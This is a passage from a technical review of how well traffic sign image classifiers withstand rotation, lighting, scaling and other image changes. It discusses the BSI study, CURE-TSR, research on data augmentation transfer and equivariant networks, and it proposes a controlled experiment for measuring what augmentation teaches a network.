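Both networks are based on Inception-v3, an image classifier design. The researchers trained the larger one, which they call "pre-trained", on ImageNet photographs and then on GTSRB. It takes images 299 pixels wide and has a clean accuracy of 99.0%. They trained the smaller, "self-trained" network on GTSRB alone. It takes images 32 pixels wide and has a clean accuracy of 97.4%.

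During training, the software randomly altered each image. It cropped the image to between 0.6 and 1.0 of its original side length, rotated it by up to 15 degrees in either direction, and changed its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by a factor of up to 0.1. It also converted about one image in ten to greyscale.

Cropping an image and scaling it back up makes the sign up to 1.67 times larger and usually moves it off centre. The networks therefore trained on enlarged and shifted signs but never on shrunken ones.

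The crops can also remove the detail that determines a sign's label. A GTSRB sign fills about 80% of the image's width, so any crop with a side below 0.8 cuts into it. Cropping a speed limit image to its right-hand 60% removes most of the first digit, so copies of "30" and "50" look nearly alike but have different labels.

The paper doesn't define the colour factor. In PyTorch's torchvision library, which has matching options, a factor of 0.1 multiplies brightness by a value between 0.9 and 1.1, but shifts hue by up to 36 degrees around the colour circle. If the researchers used those definitions, the networks trained on slight brightness changes and fairly large hue changes.

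### The tests and their scores

The geometric tests were rotation, translation, scaling, shear, blur, sharpening and mirroring. The colour tests changed brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and the number of colour levels, or removed colour altogether. Berghoff and colleagues mirrored only signs whose class stays the same when flipped. They also tested noise, changes to individual pixels and stickers on the sign.

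The reported robustness scores cover only the images that the network classifies correctly before any alteration. The score of 86.5% given for rotations of up to 15 degrees is an invented example to explain the measure, not a result for either network.

| Test | Self-trained | Pre-trained | Present in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% | Yes, up to 15 degrees |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% | Enlarging only |
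| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Brightness, same change everywhere | 93.9% | 96.6% | Yes, up to a factor of 0.1 |
| Brightness, varying across the image | 37.4% | 56.1% | No |

The paper leaves the exact ranges to a separate 2020 technical report, *Reliability Assessment of Traffic Sign Classifiers*. Without those ranges, the scores for different tests are hard to compare. The self-trained network did worse on scaling than on rotation, but the scaling range may have been harsher. Comparing the two networks on the same test is safer.

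Berghoff and colleagues call both networks relatively robust to rotation, brightness and hue, where every score is at least 93.9%. But if they used all 12,630 test images, the self-trained network misclassified about 330 of them unaltered and failed on about 750 more when the brightness was changed. For the pre-trained network, the numbers are about 130 and 425. Most of the additional images may fail only at the extremes of the brightness range; the robustness score doesn't measure this.

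The pre-trained network did better than the self-trained one on every test in the table, but worse on two others. When the testers let each pixel change slightly and independently, it scored 2.1%, against 53.5% for the self-trained network. A single sticker of varying size and position reduced the scores to 27.2% and 33.8% respectively. Someone who had only rotated and recoloured the images would have considered the pre-trained network more robust and missed both weaknesses.

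### When the light varies across the sign

Adaptive brightness, which makes some parts of the image brighter and others darker, causes the largest fall in the table. Berghoff and colleagues introduced it because real surfaces absorb and reflect light unevenly. A classifier that correctly classifies an evenly darkened sign can apparently still fail when only part of the sign is dark.

Part of the explanation may be that many networks normalise their input, which removes even changes before the first layer. For example, suppose the software divides every image $p$ by its overall size $\lVert p \rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A gain $\alpha$ then cancels out:

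$$\frac{\alpha p}{\lVert \alpha p \rVert} = \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert}$$

The classifier receives the same input at every brightness, apart from clipping and rounding. But a gain that differs between the left and right halves of the sign doesn't cancel.

An older data set, *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), shows the effect of normalisation. The team took 14 types of sign from Belgian street videos and used visual effects software to add 12 kinds of bad conditions at five strengths. The conditions include darkening, overexposure, loss of colour, shadows, haze and dirt on the lens, but no rotation, scaling or shear. The team trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clean images and tested them on 3,334 images for each condition and strength.

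Even the strongest darkening reduced these classifiers' performance by only a few percent, which Temel and colleagues attribute to normalisation. Severe overexposure reduced every classifier's performance by at least 27%. Normalisation divides by the overall size, which cannot restore highlights lost to clipping, so a good result for darkening is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle bright light.

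Shadows did much less damage in CURE-TSR than uneven brightness did in the BSI study. Accuracy fell slightly as the shadows, which were vertical bands, deepened. The scoring differs, though. Temel and colleagues gave each image one shadow pattern per strength and counted the right answers, whereas the BSI study counted an image as failed if the classifier got it wrong under any tested pattern.

The number of possible patterns grows quickly with the number of zones. With five brightness levels for the whole image, a classifier has to classify five versions correctly. If the tester divides the image into four zones and sets each one separately, there are 625. The search probably accounts for much of the fall to 37.4%, though the comparison is rough because the classifiers and patterns in the two studies also differ.

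A tester who wants to know how often real shadows would cause errors should therefore report average-case accuracy as well. It also helps to restrict the patterns to shapes that sunlight produces, such as a straight edge between light and shade. People should look at the misclassified images too, because an arbitrary patchwork of light and dark can hide a digit.

### Translation and scaling together

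On the road, a sign can be crooked, badly lit and off centre all at once. As a first step towards testing this, Berghoff and colleagues applied transformations in pairs, and for most pairs the score was lower than for either transformation alone. They give these figures for two of the pairs:

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and scaling | 94.7% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
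| Rotation and blur | 96.1% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

Some of the images that fail a pair already fail one of the two tests alone. Translation breaks 5.3% of the images and scaling breaks 7.0%. If these are entirely different images, 12.3% fail at least one of the single tests, and the combined score would be

$$100\% - 5.3\% - 7.0\% = 87.7\%$$

The actual score is 85.5%, so at least 2.2% of the images pass every tested translation and every tested scaling but fail when the two are combined. The share could be as high as 7.5% if every image that fails under translation also fails under scaling.

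This calculation assumes that all three scores come from the same network and images, and that the combined test used the same ranges as the single tests. The scaling score of 93.0% matches neither the 89.0% nor the 96.9% reported for the two networks elsewhere in the paper, and the rotation score of 96.1% doesn't match the rotation scores reported there. The pair tests evidently used a different setting, so their scores should not be mixed with those in the earlier table.

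For rotation and blur, the same reasoning does not establish whether any images fail only under the combination. The single tests break 3.9% and 3.1% of the images, so at most 7.0% fail at least one of them, and 6.5% fail the combined test. Between 0% and 2.6% of the images may therefore fail only under the combination. The paper lists a drop of 3.4 points for this pair, but measures it from the higher of the two single scores. Measured from the lower score, the drop is 2.6 points, compared with 7.5 for translation and scaling measured the same way.

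The geometry of the crop may explain why translation and scaling combine so badly. In a crop 32 pixels wide, a typical GTSRB sign is about 26 pixels wide, with a 3-pixel margin on each side. Enlarging the sign by 15% makes it about 30 pixels wide, so it still fits. Shifting it by 3 pixels without enlarging it brings it to the edge of the crop. But if the tester enlarges the sign and then shifts it, a strip about 2 pixels wide falls outside the frame. The combination is realistic because a detector produces this kind of crop when it draws its box slightly too small and off centre.

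In GTSRB, 2.2% of the images is about 270 images. The test set has 30 frames of each sign, so these could come from as few as ten physical signs. A tester should look at them before concluding that the weakness is general.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The 13 geometric and colour tests in the BSI study form 78 pairs and 286 triples, even before counting the different settings for each test. It is more practical to start with combinations that share a cause, such as the badly drawn box.

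### High scores after matching training

The highest scores in the BSI study are for hue and rotation, both of which the networks had trained on. The rotation scores don't show how much this training contributed, because the study included no otherwise identical network trained without rotations. Testing one would be the simplest way to find out.

The grey training images probably also contributed to the hue result. A network trained with one image in ten in grey learns to rely on shapes and digits, which are usually enough to tell the 43 classes apart. Its score under hue changes may therefore mean that it largely ignores hue. Ignoring hue is harmless for recognising speed limit signs but would be dangerous for recognising traffic lights.

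Scaling fits the same pattern, at least for the self-trained network. It scored only 89.0% on a range that included smaller signs, which the training crops never produced. The pre-trained network had the same augmentation but scored 96.9%, so the missing training examples can't be the whole explanation. Its earlier training on ImageNet may have helped, and so may its larger input, since shrinking a sign in a 32-pixel image leaves few pixels for the digits.

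However, training on the tested alterations doesn't guarantee a good score. Temel and colleagues added 3,080 images to their training set, all altered copies of 280 photographs already in it. The copies simulated all the tested bad conditions except haze, but average accuracy fell by 0.45%.

They then used images from a driving simulator instead, with the same conditions and 220 distinct pictures per sign type. Accuracy rose in 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and condition, and the average gain per classifier ranged from 0.2% to 2.9%. Both experiments used the same kinds of alterations, so the most likely reason for the difference is that the simulator supplied new pictures, with new angles and lighting.

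Six of the seven classifiers also improved on haze, although none of the added images contained it. Temel and colleagues had built their artificial haze partly from blur and overexposure, which were both in the added images, so haze was only partly new to the classifiers. A tester who wants to measure performance on an alteration that was not in the training images has to check how the software produces it as well as its name.

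Mirroring reduced accuracy by 6.78%, more than any other addition to the training data. A "no parking" sign has one diagonal bar, and a "no stopping" sign has two that cross. Mirroring the "no parking" sign reverses the slant of its bar, so a simple classifier trained on both versions learned a template with crossed bars for "no parking" and began to confuse the two signs.

### Reading failures by setting, class and image

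A single score for rotation shows neither where the failures are nor what might fix them. Berghoff and colleagues recommend plotting robustness over the whole range of settings. A table of results by class and angle is a good start. The numbers in this one are invented. They give the percentage of originally correct images that the classifier still gets right at each angle:

| Class | -15° | -10° | -5° | 0° | +5° | +10° | +15° |
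|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 92 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 91 |
| Keep right | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 91 | 72 |
| Priority road | 95 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 95 |

The speed limit sign gets steadily harder to classify the further it is rotated in either direction, as expected of a classifier trained on few crooked signs. Adding more rotated training images may well fix this.

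The classifier misreads "Keep right" mainly when the sign is rotated in one direction. The tester should check which wrong label it gives, because turning the arrow may make the sign resemble another class. If it does, more rotation in training could make the confusion worse.

The "priority road" sign loses about 4 points at the smallest angle and hardly any after that, which suggests that interpolation blur or the filled corners caused the drop. The tester should check the image processing before retraining the classifier.

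The next step is to look at the photographs themselves. Berghoff and colleagues did this for the self-trained network, using the "priority road" sign, a yellow diamond. They compared the images that failed a test with those that passed and found four conditions behind the failures: direct sunlight, very low brightness, objects partly covering the sign, and backgrounds similar to the sign.

These conditions were already present in the original photographs. The transformation may only have made an already difficult image hard enough to misclassify, in which case more sunlit training photographs would help more than stronger augmentation. The failures must be compared with the passing images, because if 30% of both groups are in direct sunlight, there is little evidence that sunlight contributes to the failures.

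### A few classes can cause most of the errors

*Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) shows how uneven the classes can be. The study changed only the pictogram, the drawing inside the sign, to compare the current Austrian design, a proposed new Austrian design and the German design.

The researchers began with 14 photographs of signs on Austrian motorways, replaced the pictograms with those of 24 classes, and added noise, blur, rain and similar damage. They also used five levels of reduced resolution to simulate distance. Matching images in all three designs had identical damage, so any difference in accuracy between designs had to come from the pictograms.

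Networks trained on damaged images at all five levels scored almost 99% on new images of the design they had trained on, but only 75% to 84% on another design with a slightly different drawing of a truck.

The results by level are odd. Maletzky and colleagues also trained a separate network for each level of resolution loss, and these are some of their accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
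|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | Current Austrian | 99.58% | 98.04% | 94.75% |
| Current Austrian | New Austrian | 68.21% | 71.65% | 71.26% |
| German | Current Austrian | 81.63% | 82.83% | 74.51% |

When tested on the sign design they were trained on, the networks did worse as the images became coarser. When networks trained on the current Austrian design were tested on the new one, accuracy was slightly higher on the coarse images than on the sharpest ones. Perhaps low resolution hides some of the differences between the designs. A tester who looked only at image quality would have missed the main source of errors, which was the change in design.

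Most errors came from a few classes. The German-trained networks reached 82% accuracy overall on current Austrian signs, but only 1.13% on the sign for trucks with trailers, which they usually misclassified as the plain truck sign. Every class had the same number of test images, so this class produced about 23% of all errors, and the four worst classes produced about 61%.

Maletzky and colleagues traced each of the networks' answers back to the pixels that had contributed most to it. The networks often used only part of a drawing. For the Austrian "wrong-way driver" sign, they used only two of the three cars and almost none of the arrow. This works as long as no other class has the same two cars, but a new design can remove the detail a network depends on. That might explain the trouble with the motorcycle sign, which has a rider in the current Austrian and German designs but not in the new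 one. Maletzky and colleagues caution that they would need further experiments to confirm this.

An overall score can hide such failures even more easily when the classes differ in size. If a class makes up 1% of the test images, misclassifying all of them lowers the score by only one percentage point. Zhao and colleagues point out that many kinds of sign are naturally rare, which makes them hard to learn.

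### Sequences of frames and lasting damage

The BSI study scored every image separately, but a car films each sign many times as it approaches. *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* tests three networks on three sign data sets with 13 kinds of artificial camera failure. The networks were significantly more robust to altered frames when they classified a short sequence instead of a single frame.

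A majority vote over three frames shows why this can help. If each frame has a 10% chance of a wrong answer, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is 2.8%. But a crooked sign is crooked in every frame, so the errors are not independent and the vote helps much less. When the software under test uses sequences, the tester should therefore apply a lasting change, such as a leaning post, to all frames, and a brief fault, such as a flash of glare, to only one or two.

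Worn signs are another lasting problem. In September 2026, Automotive Testing Technology International reported on AdvWT, a method that generates realistic wear on pictures of signs to find damage that misleads a classifier. Dr Lee, one of its developers, pointed out that such damage can last until someone repairs or replaces the sign. A saturation change is a poor substitute for this wear because it fades the whole image evenly.

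Berghoff and colleagues wanted compulsory, standard test criteria for safety-critical uses. In 2022 BSI began a project to develop audit requirements and testing tools for AI in vehicles. It regards the results as a first step towards a technical guideline. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (2023) proposes 50 requirements to cover AI-specific problems that existing vehicle standards do not address. Its trial audit applied three of these requirements to a traffic sign recogniser.

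## What training on transformed images carries over to

The BSI study had no control network trained without rotated images, but other researchers included such a control. They found that training on a transformation greatly improves accuracy on that transformation within the trained range. The benefit shrinks outside that range, and little or none of it carries over to unrelated transformations.

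### Inside the trained range

In 2019, Yang and colleagues used rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels for both training and testing. They ran experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives mean accuracy over five training runs. "Grid" is worst-case accuracy on the 775-point grid that Engstrom and colleagues used.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN clean | SVHN grid |
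|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, mirroring and shifts only | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Standard, random rotations and shifts | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Standard, random draws with penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Standard, worst-of-10 | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Standard, worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| Equivariant, no added rotations | 93.4% | 16.9% | 96.1% | 25.1% |
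| Equivariant, random rotations | 93.1% | 71.6% | 95.1% | 84.9% |

The network in the first row had trained on shifts of up to 4 pixels, more than the test used, so rotation probably explains most of its large drop in accuracy. Training with random rotations raised its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 49 points but, as in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, it still misclassified about four images in ten under at least one transformation within the trained range. Training with rotations of up to 30 degrees therefore doesn't guarantee correct classification even at 20 degrees.

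The penalty for changed outputs added another 15 points on CIFAR-10 without adding computation to the search, probably because it trains the model to give steady outputs as well as right labels. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using accuracy on the test grid. They also never tested beyond 30 degrees, so their results don't show whether the penalty helps at larger angles.

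In *Feature-level augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks to affine transformations*, Sandru, Georgescu and Ionescu (2022) picked a layer at random during training and shifted, rotated or rescaled the feature maps it produced. All their networks, including the baseline, also trained on input images rotated by up to 15 degrees and rescaled by factors from 0.4 to 1.15, and the test used the same limits.

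Stability was measured by how often the predicted label changed from one small step of a transformation to the next. On Tiny ImageNet, a standard ResNet-18 trained with rotations still changed its prediction at 15.7% of the one-degree steps. Feature-level augmentation reduced this to 14.4% and left accuracy about the same (71.8%, compared with 71.5% without it). The method also made predictions more stable on the other data sets, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy. These gains are modest, and nearly all the tested transformations were within the range used in training. Only the shifts went beyond it, up to 20 pixels after training on shifts of up to 15.

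### Past the edge of the range

If no training image shows a sign at 40 degrees, nothing in the training procedure rewards a correct answer there.

A simplified example shows why a network trained on small rotations may fail on larger ones. A network might recognise the white horizontal bar of a "no entry" sign using filters that each respond to edges within 10 degrees of their own direction. Upright signs require one filter, for horizontal edges. Training with rotations of up to 15 degrees encourages the network to develop two more, for edges tilted 15 degrees either way. Together the three filters cover tilts of up to 25 degrees, so accuracy holds up a little beyond the trained range. None of them responds at 40 degrees, because the network has learned to detect the bar at particular angles and has not learned a general rule for rotation.

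Dinh and Deny (2026) report this kind of decline in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*. They placed MNIST digits on random checkerboards and rotated them in steps of 36 degrees. They trained on five positions, from -72 to +72 degrees, and tested on all ten. An ordinary network's accuracy was highest inside the trained range and fell sharply outside it. A network trained on horizontal and vertical shifts separately, but not on both at once, also lost accuracy quickly on diagonal shifts.

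The network had no convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across the whole image. A real sign classifier would normally have them, so it would probably cope better with the shifts, but they give no comparable advantage with rotation.

Random starting weights also matter more outside the training range. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports ten runs of image generators trained on a limited range of angles, where the runs differed only in their random seed. All ten gave essentially identical results inside the range. Outside it, four kept an accuracy of at least 99.8%, while the other six reached at most 81.7%. These models were generators, not classifiers, but anyone who trained only one of them would have had a 40% chance of missing the problem.

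In the same experiments, models trained on angles one degree apart extrapolated far better than models trained on angles 30 degrees apart, although both handled their own training angles perfectly. A developer should therefore draw angles continuously from the range instead of using a few fixed ones.

### From one kind of transformation to another

Networks differ in how well they classify images altered in ways they were not trained on. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Regarding Transformed Input Images*, Timme, Kerdels and Peters (2020) tested three ImageNet classifiers on about 10,000 photographs. All three had been trained with random crops and mirroring but without rotation or colour changes.

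Varying the strength of the green channel between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value changed accuracy by only 8% for ResNeXt, the newest network, and by 23% for AlexNet, the oldest. The ImageNet photographs probably varied enough in colour to help without any augmentation. Rotation lowered accuracy far more, by 39% for AlexNet and 55% for VGG19. Timme and colleagues find this surprising because rotation is a common form of augmentation, but these networks had not trained on it.

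Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021), in *Beyond Lp Norms*, measured transfer directly by training a separate network on each of 24 transformations and testing every network on all 24. The five families of transformations were geometry, noise, blur, weather and a small colour family made up of brightness and gamma with contrast. They kept the worst of 50 random draws for each test image. The baseline network was trained with no augmentation, not even crops.

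The table gives the average gain over that baseline, in percentage points, on ImageNet and on a version reduced to ten classes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ten classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One geometric transformation | The same transformation | +38.7 | +27.8 |
| One geometric transformation | Other geometric transformations | +21 | +10 |
| One geometric transformation | Colour | +7 | -2 |
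| One colour transformation | The same transformation | +61.0 | +26.8 |
| One colour transformation | The other colour transformation | +56 | +20 |
| One colour transformation | Geometry | -2 | 0 |

On ImageNet, a network trained on one geometric transformation gained about a third as much on the other geometric transformations as on the one it was trained on, and nothing on colour transformations. Training on one colour transformation carried over well to other colour transformations but not to geometric ones. However, brightness and contrast are similar to begin with, since both can multiply pixel values by a constant. Another training run could easily reverse a difference of 2 points, so the negative numbers are weak evidence of harm.

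Transfer was also weaker on the harder task. Averaged over all pairs of different families, there was a gain of 2.3 points with ten classes and a loss of 0.25 points with 1,000. GTSRB has 43 classes, many of which look alike, so it is doubtful that the ten-class results apply to sign recognition.

When Sehwag and colleagues trained one network on all 24 transformations, choosing one at random for each image, its average accuracy under the worst draws rose from 21.4% to 50.0%. One network can thus learn to handle many transformations, provided the developer thinks to include them in training.

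A classifier can fail on a transformation left out of its training, even when that transformation looks similar to one it was trained on. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort photographs into 16 classes. One network was trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and then tested on images with uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. It scored close to chance on the test, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

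Networks trained on eight kinds of distortion together, but not on one type of noise, classified 11% to 14% of images with that noise correctly. Guessing gives 6%, and a network trained on that noise scores above 70%. The noise was strong, so the result shows how badly transfer can fail, and milder changes of light or angle may do less harm.

### When two alterations look alike to the network

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that training on shifted images made a CIFAR-10 network less sensitive to shifts mainly when the test images were made by the same procedure as the training images, including the same resizing and background filling. There was no sign that the network had learned to ignore shifts in general.

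What an image shows can also matter. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), networks learned to give consistent outputs when images of digits or clothing were rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, but this consistency did not carry over properly to the other data set. A sign classifier that tolerates tilted speed limit signs may therefore still fail on a tilted sign of a new design.

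Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a rule that predicts when training does carry over. They describe each alteration $t$ by its average effect on the features in the last hidden layer of a trained network:

$$f(t) = \text{average over images } x \text{ of } \big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of feature values for image $x$. The distance between a training recipe and a test corruption is then

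$$d = \min_{a} \big\lVert f(a) - \bar f_c \big\rVert$$

where $a$ runs over sampled alterations from the recipe and $\bar f_c$ is the average effect of the corruption. Taking the minimum means that a recipe counts as close if even one of its samples resembles the corruption. This fits what they saw in training, where a network needed only a small share of noisy images to handle that noise.

Researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network on each of the 512 combinations of five geometric and four colour transformations, then tested each network on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the corruptions, the distance between the training transformations and the corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error, so closer combinations usually gave fewer errors. But the correlation was poor for brightness, which is unfortunate for road scenes because the effects of changing light are among the things a tester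 most wants to predict.

The measure explains some seemingly surprising transfer. Geometric augmentation helped against motion blur, while colour augmentation did not, because the recipe laid several shifted copies of an image on top of each other, which looks like blur. Similarly, the artificial haze in CURE-TSR partly resembled what its classifiers had seen in training. Training on rotation may also help a little with blur and with partly covered signs, because interpolation slightly blurs the image and the black corners cover part of it.

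To test how far published augmentation recipes generalise, Mintun and colleagues built a second set of corruptions, about as hard as ImageNet-C but deliberately different from it. Two recipes had each lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 58% to 49%. On the new set, AugMix, which combines many simple transformations, lowered the error by 5.3 points, compared with 8.9 on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, lowered it by only 1.1 points, compared with 8.8. A broad recipe is more likely to include a transformation that resembles an unknown alteration.

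### Building the rule into the network

Another approach is to design the network so that it has to treat rotated images consistently. A network's features are equivariant to a transformation $T_\theta$ if

$$F(T_\theta(x)) = T'_\theta(F(x))$$

for every image $x$, where $F(x)$ stands for the features and $T'_\theta$ is a matching, known change of the features. Convolutional layers have roughly this property for shifts, because moving the image moves the map of features by the same amount. Invariance is the special case in which the features don't change at all.

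The equivariant network in the table from Yang and colleagues applies every filter in four orientations and in mirror image, which makes it equivariant to quarter turns. This helps little against rotations of up to 30 degrees. Without rotated training images, the network reached 16.9% on the CIFAR-10 grid, compared with 9.5% for the standard network. With rotated training images, it reached 71.6%, 13 points more than the standard network with the same augmentation, though the two networks also differed in size. The standard network with the penalty reached 73.5%.

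Sandru and colleagues found a similar mismatch with shifts. They tested a design that guarantees the same answer under circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite one. Cameras don't produce such shifts. With ordinary shifts of Caltech-256 object photographs, a ResNet-18 with this design changed its answer at 8.8% of the steps, compared with 5.8% for the baseline.

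A network's design also can't fully guarantee that rotation won't affect its results, because rotating a pixel image usually requires interpolation. The networks in *Training or Architecture?* (2021) first turn every image to a standard orientation, which would remove the effect of rotation if the arithmetic were exact. One such network, trained with rotation augmentation, scored 85.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but between 66% and 76% under the worst rotation, depending on the interpolation method.

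Dinh and Deny's network learns from examples an operation on the features that corresponds to one 36-degree rotation. Repeating the operation reaches angles that were never in the training set. At test time the system tries undoing every possible number of steps, keeps the result that best matches known upright examples and classifies that. Its accuracy was almost the same at all ten angles. However, the method has a built-in assumption that repeated steps eventually return to the start. Dinh and Deny also note that nobody has shown such methods to work outside the trained range on large, complex data sets.

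Li and Cheng (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*, used the full ImageNet. Their network processes an image along with copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and lets the results influence each other. On angles not used in training, it scored 1.34 points higher than a matched network. Their measure of how far the features depart from exact equivariance, where 0 is exact, fell from 0.983 to 0.831. The improvement is encouraging but small.

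### Larger models and more data

Large pretrained models may escape some of these limits because they were trained on more varied photographs. Mintun and colleagues compared several networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. A ResNeXt trained on a large, loosely labelled collection had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the dissimilar set. A small vision transformer had errors of 44.5% and 41.1%, while the strongest augmentation recipe they tested had errors of 41.0% and 48.3%. The ResNeXt's varied training data therefore seems to have made it more generally robust, at least against image damage.

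The evidence on geometry is less favourable. BEiT, one of the best models in the 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues, still lost 20 points under small rotations, shifts and scaling, and DINOv2 did much worse after a quarter turn. Dinh and Deny, citing studies from 2019 to 2025, describe state-of-the-art networks as brittle when objects appear in unusual poses, sizes or positions. One plausible reason is that photographers mostly hold their cameras level, so even a huge collection contains few tilted scenes, while light and colour vary in almost any collection. A developer who starts from a large pretrained model should still measure how well it handles rotated images, with and without added augmentation.

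### What augmentation costs

Training with random rotations lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on SVHN in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and by 10 points on ImageNet in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. Even a small loss matters for a sign classifier, because a drop from 99% to 98% accuracy doubles its mistakes on ordinary images.

Training on transformed images need not lower accuracy on unaltered ones. Yang and colleagues prove that if the label stays the same throughout the range, the best possible classifier for the worst rotations is also a best possible classifier for unaltered images. The proof assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, so any loss in practice comes from limited data, limited capacity or imperfect training. On SVHN, where house numbers naturally lean, every version with the penalty had higher clean accuracy than the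 standard network. Sehwag and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8% by training on all 24 transformations, but their baseline lacked even the usual crops and mirroring, which makes it easy to improve on.

The proof no longer applies when a transformation changes the label. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) presents Augerino, a method that learns the range of augmentation together with the network's weights. The range widens until widening it further would raise the training error, for instance because a rotated 6 begins to look like a 9. In one experiment, the network had to predict the angle of a rotated face, so any extra rotation would make the label wrong. The learned range shrank to 0.003 radians, or about 0.2 degrees.

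A single range of transformations for all images can still be wrong for many of them. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) uses pictures of two cartoon characters, each either upright or upside down, with the orientation as part of the label. If the boundary lies at 90 degrees, a picture tilted 40 degrees clockwise can turn only 50 degrees further clockwise before its label changes, but 130 degrees counterclockwise. A method that chose a separate range for each image came close to these limits, while Augerino, which uses one range for all images, was restricted to a narrower range.

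A "keep right" sign can be rotated less before its meaning changes if its post already leans. Training a classifier to ignore rotation or hue completely would remove the clue that separates "keep right" from "keep left", or a red light from a green one.

### An experiment that separates the cases

A tester can find out what a sign classifier has learned from augmentation by training the same network in four ways. The first network is the control and gets no augmentation. The second gets rotations of up to 15 degrees in either direction, the third gets those rotations plus small shifts, scaling and shear, and the fourth gets only colour changes. All four need the same photographs and the same number of training steps. Geirhos and colleagues trained some networks for 200 passes through the data and others for 100, and suspected that the longer training explained much of the difference between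 them.

Each version then takes the same tests:

| Training | Unaltered | Rotation 0–15° | Rotation 15–30° | Rotation 30–45° | Shift, scaling, shear | Brightness, contrast, saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | | |
| Rotation up to 15° | | | | | | |
| All geometry | | | | | | |
| Colour | | | | | | |

Each rotation band should contain the same number of angles, for example every whole degree from 1 to 15, 16 to 30 and 31 to 45 in both directions. Arrow signs lose their meaning before 45 degrees, so the tester should leave them out of all three bands so that each band contains the same signs. Li and Cheng also keep trained and held-out angles apart, because an average over all angles doesn't show the results for the held-out ones.

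The black corners left by rotation can also mislead the tester, because they grow with the angle and reach 17% of the image at 45 degrees. The tester can keep the black area the same at all angles by blacking out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the crop, in training and in every test. On GTSRB crops, this slightly trims the tips of triangular signs but leaves round signs whole.

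The cells should hold average-case accuracy, and a second copy of the table should hold worst-case accuracy, both over all test images. The robustness score is less suitable here because it would score each network on a different set of images, those the network classifies correctly before any transformation. Each row should also give the mean, lowest and highest results over several random seeds. If six seeds in ten fail outside the range, as in the diffusion experiment, there is about a 6% chance that none of three seeds will fail, and about a 1% chance that none of five will.

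Suppose the control scores 96%, 80% and 55% in the three rotation bands, and the network trained on rotation scores 98%, 86% and 56%. The gains of 2, 6 and 1 points mean that training helped somewhat beyond 15 degrees but had almost stopped helping by 45. The gain is larger in the second band than in the first only because the control made more errors there, so the tester should also compare the share of errors that training removed, which was half in the first band, 30% in the second and 2% in the third.

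If the gains were equally strong in all three bands, the network might have learned something general about rotation. The tester should first check whether the colour-trained network improved by the same amount. If it did, the gains probably come from more varied training in general. If the control already scores nearly as well at 45 degrees as at 0, the test is too easy to show any effect of augmentation.

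The last two columns show transfer between kinds of transformation. If the rotation-trained network improves on shear but not on brightness, it matches the pattern that Sehwag and colleagues found, and the developer needs to add colour changes separately. A score below the control's on most seeds, in any column, suggests that the training made performance worse there. If results agree between seeds up to 15 degrees but vary widely beyond that, performance at larger angles depends on the random seed, and a good result from one trained network is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

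The tester also has to avoid tuning the augmentation on the transformations used for the final test. Adjusting it until the brightness results look good turns brightness into a trained transformation. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the transformations, using some for development and keeping dissimilar ones for the final test. For example, a tester could tune with brightness and shear, and look at the results for hue and perspective changes only after fixing the training recipe.

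## Whether the check predicts performance under real viewpoints and lighting

A sign classifier can do well on hue and perspective changes it never trained on and still misread real signs at dusk or from the next lane. Evidence so far suggests that the check predicts real performance when the transformation closely resembles the real change, and predicts little otherwise. Most of that evidence dates from 2018 to 2020, and much of it concerns everyday objects, shopfronts and clothes rather than road signs.

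### Comparing several models on altered and real images

The tester needs to compare several classifiers to see whether those that handle altered copies better also handle real changes in viewpoint and lighting better. One classifier isn't enough, because almost any classifier does worse on both altered copies and unfamiliar photographs.

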